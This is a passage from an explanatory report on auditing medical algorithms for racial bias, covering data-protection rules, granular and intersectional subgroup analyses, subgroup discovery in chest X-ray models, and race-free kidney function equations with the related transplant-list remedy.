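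A newer rule, HTI-5, removes these "model card" requirements. ONC published it in the Federal Register on October 28 as *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). It takes effect on December 27, except for some parts that take effect on January 1, so the old requirements formally remain in place for most of December 2026. According to *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, by the law firm Reed Smith, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI when it proposed the change. The rule as a whole is expected to save $1.55 billion, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

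Auditors lose some information, but the loss is limited because a model card described only the developer's own tests, and a model can perform differently at another hospital, as the X-ray studies showed. Hospitals can still ask for the same information when they buy software. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) offers them a pre-purchase checklist and sample contract clauses, though a small hospital may have little power to insist on the clauses.

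Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers paper flowcharts as well as AI. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

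This duty concerns race as an input, so it would not have led a hospital to examine the care-management algorithm, which did not use race. The general ban still applies to such a tool, but someone has to find the problem first, which requires an audit that groups patients by race.

### When EU law allows sensitive data in an audit

Auditors in the European Union face a different obstacle, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of the data they need. It forbids processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or, with safeguards, scientific research.

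The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a narrow permission for developers of high-risk AI systems, a class that includes many medical devices. Article 10 allows them to process sensitive data in exceptional cases when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet several conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The developer limits reuse of the data, protects them with measures such as pseudonyms, and controls who has access.
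- No other organisation receives the data.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was necessary.

The Digital Omnibus amended the Act in 2026. In its original proposal, the European Commission sought to move this permission into a new Article 4a and extend it to developers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI, such as hospitals, where the processing is necessary and proportionate.

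The permission does not require hospitals to ask patients about race, so it helps auditors only if the data exist. The duty to delete the data also makes it harder to repeat an audit on the same patients. Repeating the audit is the main precaution against late entries and would help to show whether a correction had lasted.

### Auditing where nobody records race

France is known for avoiding racial statistics. Its data protection law has restricted the processing of data on racial or ethnic origin since 1978. In 2007 the Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation, held that studies of diversity may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. The national hospital database records patients' age, sex and area of residence, but not their race.

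French researchers commonly use nationality and country of birth instead, and some surveys also ask where people's parents were born. An auditor with this data could compare a model's sensitivity for patients born in France and patients born in North Africa. Birthplace is easier to define than race and less likely to change between forms. It can also be medically useful, because some infections are more common in some countries than in others.

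Birthplace, whether the patient's or the parents', is a poor guide to discrimination based on appearance. A Black patient whose family comes from Martinique, which is part of France, counts as French-born with French-born parents, as do the grandchildren of immigrants. If a model or a clinician treats these patients worse, a comparison by birthplace will mix them with the White majority and shrink the measured gap, just as random errors in recorded race do.

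Auditors can also group patients by the poverty of the area where they live. This may show that a model works badly for people in poor areas, but not whether race makes a difference within an area. A race-swap test of a language model needs no race records, and neither does an image audit in which specialists grade skin tone from the photographs. Neither method can detect a biased label like the one in the care-management algorithm, which researchers found only because the hospital had recorded its patients' race.

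## Studies that redraw the groups

An auditor with reliable race data still has to decide how finely to divide the patients. A model can perform equally well for Asian and White patients overall and still fail Korean patients, and an audit of coarse groups would miss this. Researchers have tried splitting the usual categories and combining race with sex and age. They have also used algorithms to find poorly served patients without using race.

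### Twenty-six groups in one emergency department

*Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) is the founding study of granular groups. It used 418,000 visits by 201,000 patients from MIMIC-IV-ED, the Boston emergency records later used for race-swap tests. At registration, patients could choose a coarse category such as "Asian" or a narrower one such as "Asian - Chinese". Within each coarse category, the researchers treated patients who gave no narrower one as a separate granular group. This made 26 granular groups, 22 of them named, within four coarse groups.

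| Coarse group | Visits | Named granular groups | Visits with only the coarse category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 18,321 | Chinese, Indian, Southeast Asian, Korean | 39% |
| Black | 92,168 | Cape Verdean, African, Caribbean | 83% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 35,205 | Ten, including Puerto Rican, Dominican and Cuban | 9% |
| White | 244,093 | Russian, Brazilian, Portuguese, Eastern European, other European | 92% |

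The study covered five risk scores, none of which used race as an input. Two of them, NEWS and CART, are established scores that hospitals calculate from age and vital signs. The researchers trained the other three on the Boston data with 64 inputs, including the patient's complaint and the triage level a nurse assigned. Each trained model predicted one outcome: hospital admission (about 45% of visits), death in hospital or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours (6%), or a return to the emergency department within 72 hours (3%).

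The four measures were the false positive rate, the false negative rate, AUROC and AUPRC. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises the positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the outcome rate, so the measure tends to be higher where the outcome is common.

Three outcomes, four measures and four coarse groups gave 48 combinations to check for hidden differences in the trained models. In 34 of them, at least one granular group differed significantly from its coarse group after a Bonferroni correction.

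The researchers then asked whether performance varied more within the coarse groups or between them. Suppose the false negative rates of the four coarse groups are 22%, 24%, 26% and 28%. Their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 2.2 percentage points. If the five Asian granular groups have rates of 16%, 20%, 24%, 28% and 32%, the spread within the Asian group is 5.7 points. If the spreads within the other three coarse groups are 2, 3 and 4 points, the average spread within groups is 3.7 points, larger than the 2.2-point spread between groups.

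In the real data, the spread within coarse groups was larger for nine of the 12 pairs of outcome and measure, and sometimes more than twice as large. An audit of only the four coarse groups would have missed most of this variation.

For example, the researchers followed Census guidance and counted Brazilian patients as White, although some scholars dispute that choice. On all three outcomes, the trained models had a significantly lower AUPRC for Brazilian patients than for White patients as a whole. But Brazilian patients made only 1,466 of the 244,093 visits by White patients (0.6%), so their results barely affected the overall figure for White patients.

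The same imbalance affects how to read the main result, because the comparison gives each granular group equal weight, whether it has 800 visits or 225,000. The result shows that performance for some small groups is very different from performance for the rest of their coarse group, but not that the coarse figure is wrong for most patients.

### How much of the variation is noise

Results for small groups vary more by chance, which would make the spread within coarse groups look too large. Movva and colleagues checked for this by shrinking the coarse groups to match the average size of the granular ones. The spread between coarse groups was still smaller than the spread within them for the same nine pairs.

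This check helps, but the average size doesn't represent such unequal groups well. The mean granular group has about 15,000 visits, while half of the groups have fewer than 1,600. The smallest groups contribute the most noise. At the overall rate of 3%, for example, the 779 visits by Cuban patients would include only about 23 returns within 72 hours.

The confidence intervals may also be too narrow. The researchers split the patients at random 1,000 times, each time training the models on 30% of them and testing on the other 70%, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Because any two test sets share most of their patients, the results vary less than they would with new patients. For a simple rate, the spread across such splits is √(0.3 / 0.7), or about 65%, of the usual standard error. Some of the 34 significant differences might therefore not be significant under a stricter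 test, though the Bonferroni correction provides some protection.

Other evidence suggests that noise is not the whole explanation. If small numbers in the training data were the main problem, the models should have done worst for the smallest groups, but no measure was significantly related to group size for admission or critical outcomes.

The study is also limited because about 80% of the patients gave no narrower category. They may not identify with one, may not have found theirs on the form, or may not have known that the hospital wanted it. Some patients in the unspecified Asian group are presumably Korean or Chinese, so the named groups are incomplete. The study covers only one hospital, and the researchers warn against assuming that the results would hold for Brazilian patients elsewhere.

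### How much follows from outcome rates

Since outcome rates affect error rates even in a faultless model, the gaps could exist because some groups are admitted more often than others. The data support this in part. Across the 26 groups, AUPRC and both error rates followed the outcome rate, with rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.88 in size. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly.)

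Brazilian patients were less likely than other White patients to be admitted to hospital, and the model produced more false negatives and fewer false positives for them. Movva and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model underestimated their risk, but the error rates alone cannot establish that, as the earlier heart attack example showed.

AUROC is a better test because it does not depend mathematically on the outcome rate, and the two were uncorrelated across these groups. In six of the 12 combinations of outcome and coarse group, at least one granular group had a significantly different AUROC, whereas the false positive rate differed in all 12. So hidden differences remain when outcome rates are set aside, but they are less widespread than the main result suggests.

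Two further findings point to causes other than outcome rates. First, patients in different granular groups had different conditions. Among Asian patients, for instance, an underactive thyroid was more common in Indian patients and kidney failure was more common in Chinese patients. Second, the same inputs were linked to different risks in different granular groups. For admission and critical outcomes, a model that could weight each input differently for each granular group fitted the data significantly better in every coarse group.

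The nurse's triage level was one such input. Its link with critical outcomes varied between granular groups within three of the four coarse groups. If nurses assigned levels consistently, the same level should mean the same risk for everyone. A problem in triage may therefore have carried over into the models. Adding a fixed correction for each group would not remove it, because patients within each group would still be ranked in the same order.

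Calibration could help settle whether the models misjudge particular groups. In eight of the 12 combinations of coarse group and outcome, at least one granular group had a significantly different calibration error. But the researchers' measure averages the size of the errors and ignores their direction, so chance errors don't cancel out. If 100 patients each have a 50% risk, the share admitted will differ from 50% by about four points on average, even if the model predicts that risk correctly. For admission, the calibration error across all patients was only 2.5%, so the models would tend to look worse calibrated for small groups than they are.

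### Tests in two Californian health systems

Two later studies tested PREVENT, the cardiovascular risk equations discussed earlier that do not use race, in granular groups. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, studied 361,778 patients of Sutter Health in Northern California. Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups*, studied 542,848 members of Kaiser Permanente in Southern California. These studies only partly repeat the Boston study, because the outcome is years away and the researchers divided fewer coarse groups. The table shows the concordance index, which measures how well the equations rank patients by risk, for heart attacks, strokes, heart failure and related deaths combined.

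| Group | Sutter Health | Kaiser Permanente |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.79 | 0.764 |
| Asian, all | 0.83 | 0.773 |
| Chinese | 0.83 | 0.806 |
| Filipino | 0.79 | 0.760 |
| Japanese | 0.79 | 0.757 |
| Korean | 0.82 | 0.748 |
| Vietnamese | 0.83 | 0.738 |
| Indian (Sutter) or South Asian (Kaiser) | 0.85 | 0.761 |

At Kaiser, results for the Asian groups span 0.068, compared with 0.016 across the White, Asian and Pacific Islander groups. This resembles the Boston result, but seven groups with these margins of error would span about 0.04 by chance alone. At Sutter, results span 0.06 both within the Asian group and between the main coarse groups, and results for the Hispanic groups barely differ. Yan and colleagues describe the differences within coarse groups as small.

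The groups with the worst rankings also differ between the two health systems. Vietnamese patients came last at Kaiser but matched the Asian average at Sutter, where only 69 of them had an event. An auditor could not safely apply a list of poorly served groups from one health system to another.

The differences in calibration at Kaiser are more convincing. The basic equations predicted 1.39 times as many events as occurred among Korean patients (95% interval 1.24 to 1.56), but only 1.06 times as many among Filipino patients (1.02 to 1.11). If the error were the same at every level of risk, a Korean patient with a predicted risk of 10% would have a true risk of about 7%. Doctors who relied on the prediction might prescribe unnecessary drugs.

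Merging categories can also hide errors that run in opposite directions. The equations predicted 1.18 times as many events as occurred among Asian patients, but only 0.86 times as many among Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. Because the Asian group is 14 times as large, the ratio of predicted to actual events in a merged group would be about 1.15. An auditor would conclude that the equations overestimate risk for the whole group and would miss the underestimate for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients.

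Together, the studies support checking granular groups wherever the data allow it, but not a general rule that differences within coarse groups are larger than differences between them. Detail is also missing in California, where 24% of Kaiser's Asian patients gave no narrower category.

### Combining race with sex and age

An intersectional group, such as Black women over 65, combines two or more characteristics. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" because laws against race and sex discrimination, applied separately, failed to capture what Black women experienced (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022, *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*).

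Each added characteristic multiplies the number of such groups. The 26 granular groups in the Boston data, two sexes and four age bands give 26 × 2 × 4 = 208 groups, and adding three types of insurance gives 624. An auditor might also want broader combinations, such as all Korean women or everyone over 75. Without insurance, including these brings the total to 27 × 3 × 5 − 1 = 404, because each characteristic gains an "any" option and the group containing all patients is excluded.

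Finer divisions also make each group smaller. If the 779 visits by Cuban patients were spread evenly over two sexes and four age bands, each group would have about 97 visits and three returns to the emergency department. Three returns are too few to estimate a model's sensitivity reliably.

Dividing patients into more groups also widens the largest measured gap by chance. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% in every group, and an auditor has 2,000 ill patients. With four groups of 500, the highest and lowest measured sensitivities will typically differ by about four points. With 40 groups of 50, they will typically differ by about 24 points.

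Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases*, used All of Us, a large US health research dataset, to rebuild two published models, one for bleeding linked to a class of antidepressants and one for stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. Gaps between combinations of race and gender were larger than gaps for either characteristic alone. But most were about as large as the gaps expected from assigning people to groups at random. The larger gaps are therefore weak evidence that the models performed worse for particular combinations of race and gender.

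A minimum group size only partly protects against unreliable estimates. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), an audit of models that predict death in hospital, lists three-way groups with at least five deaths and advises readers to consider each result alongside the group's size. If a model flagged four of the five patients who died in such a group, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 38% to 96%. In some datasets, even coarse groups are too small. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) reports intervals for accuracy that are 21 percentage points wide for White patients and 67 to 100 points wide for every other racial group.

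Roy and colleagues limited their simulated audit to three intersections chosen in advance. The drawback of this precaution is that an auditor has to suspect a problem before looking for it.

### Training on the finest labels

If granular groups matter for checking a model, developers might expect training it with granular labels to improve it. Wang and colleagues tested this with Californians' answers to a Census Bureau survey. Their models predicted incomes and commute lengths, not medical outcomes. Race was an input to the models as well as the variable for comparing groups.

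Researchers trained an ordinary neural network and five methods designed to make predictions fairer, using three versions of the data. The first version had a single label for all Asian and Pacific Islander people, the second had two, and the third had more than ten, such as Hmong and Cambodian. The researchers compared every model's results across the narrow groups in the third version, whichever labels it was trained with. They measured the largest difference between any two groups in the average score the model gave people who had the outcome, which is similar to a gap in sensitivity.

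The finest labels did not always give the smallest gap. For journeys to work, the smallest gap, 0.03, came from a method trained with two labels. The researchers suggest that a model may learn accidental patterns in a very small group, or that some groups are similar enough to benefit from being treated as one.

A second experiment shows when one group's data can substitute for another's. The researchers trained models on one group at a time, with equal numbers of people, and tested them all on Black women. When the models predicted income, the AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.77 whichever group they were trained on. For journeys to work, the AUROC was 0.67 after training on Black women but 0.59 after training on White men, so a developer working on that task with few Black women in the data would have good reason to collect more.

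Wang and colleagues advise choosing training labels by experiment but evaluating at the finest level available, with error bars for small groups. This is sensible because merging groups can help a model during training but can only hide differences in an audit.

### Searching for groups that a model serves badly

An audit can use an algorithm to search for groups instead of relying on groups chosen in advance. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) describes one such approach, developed by Michael Kearns and colleagues. One algorithm, the learner, fits a model. Another, the auditor, searches combinations of recorded characteristics for the group with the greatest unfairness, and the learner adjusts the model in response.

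Wang and colleagues pointed out in a 2022 study that this method weights each gap by the size of the group. A 30-point gap for 1% of patients would count as 0.3, while a five-point gap for 10% of patients would count as 0.5. The search would report the second group first, although the model fails members of the first group far more often.

Subgroup discovery goes further and needs no recorded characteristics. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, applied it to a model that detects an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from Stanford. Their method has four steps:

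1. A separate model, trained on everyday pictures and their captions, turns each X-ray into a list of features.
2. The heart model supplies its own prediction for the same image.
3. A clustering algorithm puts images with similar features and predictions together. The researchers fitted it on 22,263 images, then used it to sort another 22,281 into 15 groups.
4. The researchers compare the heart model's performance in each group with its performance on all other images, and check which recorded characteristics are unusually common in the group.

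The clustering did not use race or the correct diagnosis. Accuracy, the share of images the model classified correctly, ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the discovered groups. It ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on recorded characteristics, including race, age, other diseases and the angle of the X-ray. The table gives some of the results.

| Group | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
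|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.87 | 47% | 94% | 0.86 |
| White patients | 0.87 | 43% | 94% | 0.85 |
| Black patients | 0.83 | 60% | 89% | 0.86 |
| Asian patients | 0.86 | 48% | 93% | 0.86 |
| Discovered group A5: high predicted scores | 0.61 | 98% | 2% | 0.67 |
| Discovered group A10: high scores, pacemakers | 0.76 | 77% | 76% | 0.87 |
| Discovered group A0: men with high body-mass index | 0.89 | 10% | 95% | 0.77 |
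| Discovered group A7: taken from behind, otherwise unexplained | 0.92 | 44% | 96% | 0.89 |

The comparison makes subgroup discovery look more powerful than it is. The clustering uses the model's predictions, and group A5 consists almost entirely of images that the model flagged. In a group of only flagged images, sensitivity must be 100%, specificity zero, and accuracy equal to the positive predictive value. The lowest accuracy, 0.61, therefore mostly reflects that about 61% of these flagged patients had an enlarged heart, and does not identify a kind of patient for whom the model works badly.

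Three of the 15 groups stood out for high predicted scores. Without them, accuracy ranged from 0.83 to 0.92, a narrower range than for recorded characteristics. Disease rates also contribute to the accuracy gaps, since the share of images showing an enlarged heart varied from 8% to 61% across the discovered groups. Bissoto and colleagues point to differences in sensitivity and AUROC as evidence that disease rates do not fully explain the gaps, but only group A5 had a significantly different AUROC.

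The method did find one useful group, A10, in which pacemakers were common. The researchers retrained the model to do better on that group, without giving it labels showing which images had pacemakers. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on images with pacemaker labels. There were only 200 of these, so the improvement is uncertain. In a separate test, the researchers added two artificial marks to the X-rays, and the algorithm separated all four combinations of marks.

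These methods do not replace an audit by race. The discovered groups mostly reflected how staff took the image, and the only racial category linked to any of them was Pacific Islander, in A10. An auditor who looked only at those groups would have missed a difference that the ordinary comparison by race found: the model had higher sensitivity and lower specificity for Black patients than for others. Unequal disease rates may explain some of this difference, since the published figures imply that about 20% of Black patients' images and 14% of White patients' images showed an enlarged heart.

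### Chance findings and groups without names

An algorithm that searches many possible groups will find one with poor results. The safeguard is to find the groups in one set of patients and measure performance in another, as Bissoto and colleagues did. After they applied a Bonferroni correction, accuracy still differed significantly in 11 of the 15 groups. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but statistical significance does not solve the problem of grouping images by the model's own predictions.

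The groups also depend on the auditor's tools. When the researchers replaced the general image model with one trained on biomedical images and text, the performance gaps were similar but the groups were different. Four of the new groups were linked to lung diseases, but none of the original groups had been. One new group consisted of older patients, and the group of men with a high body-mass index disappeared.

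Some discovered groups have no known explanation. Two had similar recorded characteristics, but the model's sensitivity was 39% in one and 15% in the other. Hospitals can still act on such a finding. Bissoto and colleagues recommend using the algorithm to assign each new X-ray to a group and sending those in the worst group to a specialist. This could protect patients even if nobody knows what they have in common.

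Groups found by clustering are less useful for holding hospitals accountable. Patients cannot complain that a hospital treats their group unfairly if they don't know that the group exists. Discrimination law protects people on grounds such as race, sex and disability, not membership of a cluster. A hospital that reran the clustering after a software update might also find that the group with the worst results last year no longer existed, without knowing whether the model had improved.

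In *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018), Benthall and Haynes argue that systems that ignore race reproduce existing inequality, while systems that use racial categories rely on classifications that are themselves unequal. They proposed having an algorithm find "race-like" groups, which means clustering people rather than images. Critics objected, and in their 2022 study Wang and colleagues warn that reclassifying people without human oversight can be harmful in itself, because it may put them in a category they reject. That objection is weaker when an auditor uses the clusters only to locate errors, not to assign identities.

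### How fairness researchers choose racial categories

Most researchers use named categories but seldom explain their choice. In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) examined 60 papers from a leading algorithmic fairness conference between 2018 and 2020 that mentioned race. Only 24 used specific racial categories, and they used 14 different schemes. The most common scheme, found in 11 papers, compared only Black and White people. No paper used the exact US census categories.

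Only 13 of the 60 papers gave a reason for their grouping scheme. Some researchers kept the categories already in their data, and others needed two groups because their algorithm could not handle more. Four papers used more than one scheme, and only one of these explained why. It merged small groups to make its statistics more reliable.

Only three of the 24 papers reported how they classified multiracial people, and each did it differently. One put them in a "mixed" group, one counted them as "other", and one left them out. This choice can change a result considerably. Suppose a model missed 16 of 40 ill patients who gave American Indian as their only race, and 12 of 60 who gave American Indian and a second race. The false negative rate for American Indian patients is 40% if the auditor excludes the second group and 28% if the auditor includes it.

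Abdu and colleagues warn that undisclosed choices of this kind leave room for manipulation. An auditor who wanted a model to pass could try several classification schemes and report the one with the most favorable results. Their study does not show that anyone did so. Only one researcher coded the papers. The papers were not specifically about medicine and are now at least six years old, so the figures may not describe current medical audits.

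Audits can reasonably use different schemes, since an audit of skin images and an audit of access to care may need different groups. But readers can judge a scheme only if they know how the researchers chose it. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes a standard form, called a CIRCSheet, for recording the categories in a dataset or model and the assumptions behind them. In an audit, the form is most useful if the auditor completes it before calculating any results, when they cannot yet know which grouping would make the model look fair.

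## Studies that remove race or replace it with something measured

Several medical calculators used race as an input for decades, and many doctors now want it removed. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties have moved away from such tools. But race helped these calculators predict because it stood in for something else, such as a gene, an incomplete medical history or the amount of pigment in the skin. That factor remains after a developer removes race. An auditor who still groups patients by race can check how the removal affected each group and whether a direct measurement would work better.

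### The race multiplier in kidney equations

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the rate at which the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute, adjusted to a standard body size. Measuring it directly means injecting a substance and timing how fast the body clears it, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly.

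In the studies behind the equations, Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. The developers therefore multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.21 in the 1999 equation and by 1.159 in its 2009 successor. The stated reason in 1999 was that Black people have more muscle on average. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues call this a misconception in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026).

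The multiplier mattered most near the thresholds doctors use to make decisions. A patient can usually join the US kidney transplant waiting list once the estimate is 20 or lower. Under the 2009 equation, a Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 had an official estimate of 20.9, too high to join the list. The unadjusted estimate had to fall to 17.3 before the patient qualified, or to 16.5 under the older equation.

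### How accuracy changed for each group

In 2021 a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended a creatinine equation that does not use race. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) developed it in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* and compared it with the alternatives on 4,050 people whose GFR had been measured directly, 14% of them Black. The table gives the median error in each group.

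| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| The same equation with the multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| New creatinine equation, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, with race | 2.5 too high | 0.6 too high | 1.9 |

The old equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function, but removing race more than doubled the gap in error between the groups. Some hospitals had just deleted the race multiplier from the old equation, which produced the largest error for Black patients. The new equation fits one line to everybody, which divides the error between the groups. Inker and colleagues varied the share of Black participants in the fitting data from zero to 100%, and this changed the error in each group but not the gap between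 them.

For Black patients, the new equation's error is about as large as the old one's but in the opposite direction. The new error will tend to bring forward a diagnosis or referral instead of delaying it, though it could also lead a doctor to withhold a drug that the kidneys clear. The new equation also makes other patients' kidneys look slightly healthier than they are. For every creatinine equation, at least 85% of estimates in both groups were within 30% of the measured value, a level of accuracy that many clinicians accept. But a 30% margin is wide near the transplant limit, where a patient whose GFR is 20 could get an estimate anywhere from 14 to 26.

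Measuring cystatin C can avoid this compromise. The kidneys filter this protein from the blood, as they do creatinine, but its level depends much less on race. *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD* (Hsu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) compared Black participants with others of the same age, sex and measured GFR. Creatinine was 10.7% higher in the Black participants, but cystatin C differed by only 0.03%. Inker and colleagues found that a new equation using creatinine and cystatin C, but not race, was more accurate than the new creatinine equation and had a smaller gap between the groups.

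Later evidence agrees. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) pooled earlier studies and found that estimates from cystatin C alone were on average 0.5 too high for Black patients and 0.1 too low for others, with neither error distinguishable from zero. AJMC's *Dual-Biomarker Approach Best for Equitable Kidney Disease Risk Assessment, New Data Find* describes an analysis that also favoured using both substances, this time because of how well the estimates tracked kidney failure and death. Practice has changed slowly. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted even the race-free creatinine equation unevenly.

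An auditor of these equations also has to choose patients carefully. One group of researchers had reported that the 2009 equation was more accurate for Black patients without its multiplier, but they had looked only at patients whose measured GFR was below 45. *Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates* used the same cohort but selected patients whose estimated GFR was below 45, and found no bias with the multiplier.

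A small example explains the disagreement. Suppose two patients estimated at 40 are measured at 30 and 50, and two estimated at 60 are measured at 50 and 70. The estimates are right on average. But an auditor who kept only patients measured below 45 would have one patient, measured at 30 and estimated at 40, and would conclude that the equation overestimates. In the real data, selecting by measured GFR produced this apparent error in non-Black patients too. Doctors see only the estimate when they decide, so an auditor should normally select by the estimate, just as an auditor of a risk score compares patients with equal scores.

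### Muscle, ancestry and a gene

Hsu and colleagues studied 1,248 people with chronic kidney disease to find out what race had been a proxy for. At the same creatinine level, age and sex, Black participants had a measured GFR 12.8% higher than other participants. If muscle explained the difference, adjusting for body measurements related to muscle should have removed it. Adjusting for several, including lean body mass and the creatinine in participants' urine, reduced it only to 8.7%.

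They also replaced race with each person's percentage of African genetic ancestry. For Black participants, the median underestimate was 3.99 with neither variable, 1.11 with race and 1.33 with ancestry. Ancestry did no better than race because it divided the study's participants in almost the same way. The median share of African ancestry was 82.6% among Black participants and 0.2% among the others.

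Particular genetic variants may explain differences in creatinine better than overall ancestry does. In *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene* (2025), Sharma, Astore and colleagues analysed the genomes of 18,979 Americans with African and European ancestry and no diagnosed kidney disease. Creatinine was higher in people with more African ancestry. The researchers traced much of this difference to variants near GATM, a gene for an enzyme that helps the body make creatine, which muscles turn into creatinine. Once they accounted for ten variants, the link between ancestry and creatinine fell by almost 90% and was no longer statistically significant.

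If this is right, the race multiplier was partly a crude substitute for a genetic test. The main variant makes up 41% of copies of that stretch of DNA in people of African ancestry and 0.1% in Europeans. At a frequency of 41%, about 35% of people of African ancestry would carry no copy, and a multiplier based on race or ancestry would adjust their results for a variant they don't have.

The researchers chose the ten variants and tested them in the same people, which tends to exaggerate how much such variants explain. They also had no direct measurements of GFR and used diagnosis codes to exclude people with kidney disease, so some with undiagnosed disease may have remained in the sample. A new equation based on these variants would first need testing against measured GFR. Cystatin C already avoids most of the problem without a DNA test.

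### Returning lost waiting time

Patients who had joined the transplant list late because of the old multiplier were still at a disadvantage under a new equation, since time on the list raises a patient's priority for a kidney. In January 2023 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which oversees US transplants, required every centre to search the records of its Black candidates. A candidate qualified for extra time if a past test gave an estimate of 20 or lower without the multiplier but above 20 with it.

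A March 2026 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues evaluated the policy. It covered 181,314 candidates, according to HealthDay (2026). By June 2025, 21,119 of them had received extra time, with a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years.

The researchers used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend to the data before a policy and another to the data after it, then measures the jump between them. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* reports that the transplant rate among Black candidates jumped by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95% interval 3.5 to 7.0), then declined by 0.10 per 1,000 each month. The rate among all other candidates did not jump significantly, and its later decline was the same.

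The comparison group makes the result more convincing, because a general increase in donated kidneys, for example, should have raised the rate for everyone. But the data began only a year before the policy, which is a short time to establish a trend. The transplant network had also banned race-based estimates in July 2022, halfway through that year, and the design cannot fully separate the effects of the two changes. The study also does not establish whether the policy helped patients live longer, and Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* says longer-term outcomes need further research.

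The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) quotes an outside expert, L. Ebony Boulware, who said the findings suggest that the policy did not harm patients of other races. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence of a benefit, because other candidates outnumbered Black candidates by more than two to one. Even if every extra kidney would otherwise have gone to them, their transplant rate would have fallen by only about 2.4 per 1,000 listings, and a partial loss would be harder to detect. But the total number of transplants rose during the study, so the extra kidneys need not have come from anyone else.

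Many Black candidates received no extra time. Khazanchi put the share who did at fewer than one in three, although dividing the 21,119 recipients by the 56,344 Black candidates in the analysis gives 37%. By June 2025, 7,484 of those with extra time had received a kidney. The policy also addressed only one cause of a large disparity. In *Identifying when racial and ethnic disparities arise*, 75.9% of White candidates and 58.1% of Black candidates received a transplant within five years of joining the list.

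Some candidates received no extra time because their records were missing. Obayemi and colleagues examined 274 Black patients at a large Chicago centre whom the national system had identified as possible candidates for extra time. Of these, 109 (40%) received it. Another 104 (38%) had no suitable old laboratory results on file, and the rest had died, left the list or already received a transplant. Patients who first learn of their kidney disease when they need emergency dialysis may have no earlier results to find, so the remedy was least available to some of the people the health system had served worst. Centres also needed to have recorded patients' race to find anyone who qualified.

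### Family history that predicts cancer in only one group

In a model of colorectal cancer, race may have adjusted for a difference in the data, whereas in the kidney equations it adjusted for a difference in the body. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) studied 77,836 adults from the south-eastern United States, 69% of them Black and the rest White. Most had joined the study through community health centres.

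A family history of colorectal cancer normally signals a higher risk. White participants who reported one had 1.74 times the odds of developing the disease within ten years, but among Black participants the ratio was 0.98, meaning that a reported family history had almost no association with the disease. Black participants were also less likely to report a family history (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they did not know (7.2% against 4.4%), although they developed the cancer slightly more often.

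The researchers then compared two models with the same medical and lifestyle inputs. Only one used race, giving Black participants a different starting risk and letting family history count differently for them.

| | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio for family history, White participants | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Odds ratio for family history, Black participants | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| AUROC, White participants | 0.612 | 0.613 |
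| AUROC, Black participants | 0.608 | 0.611 |
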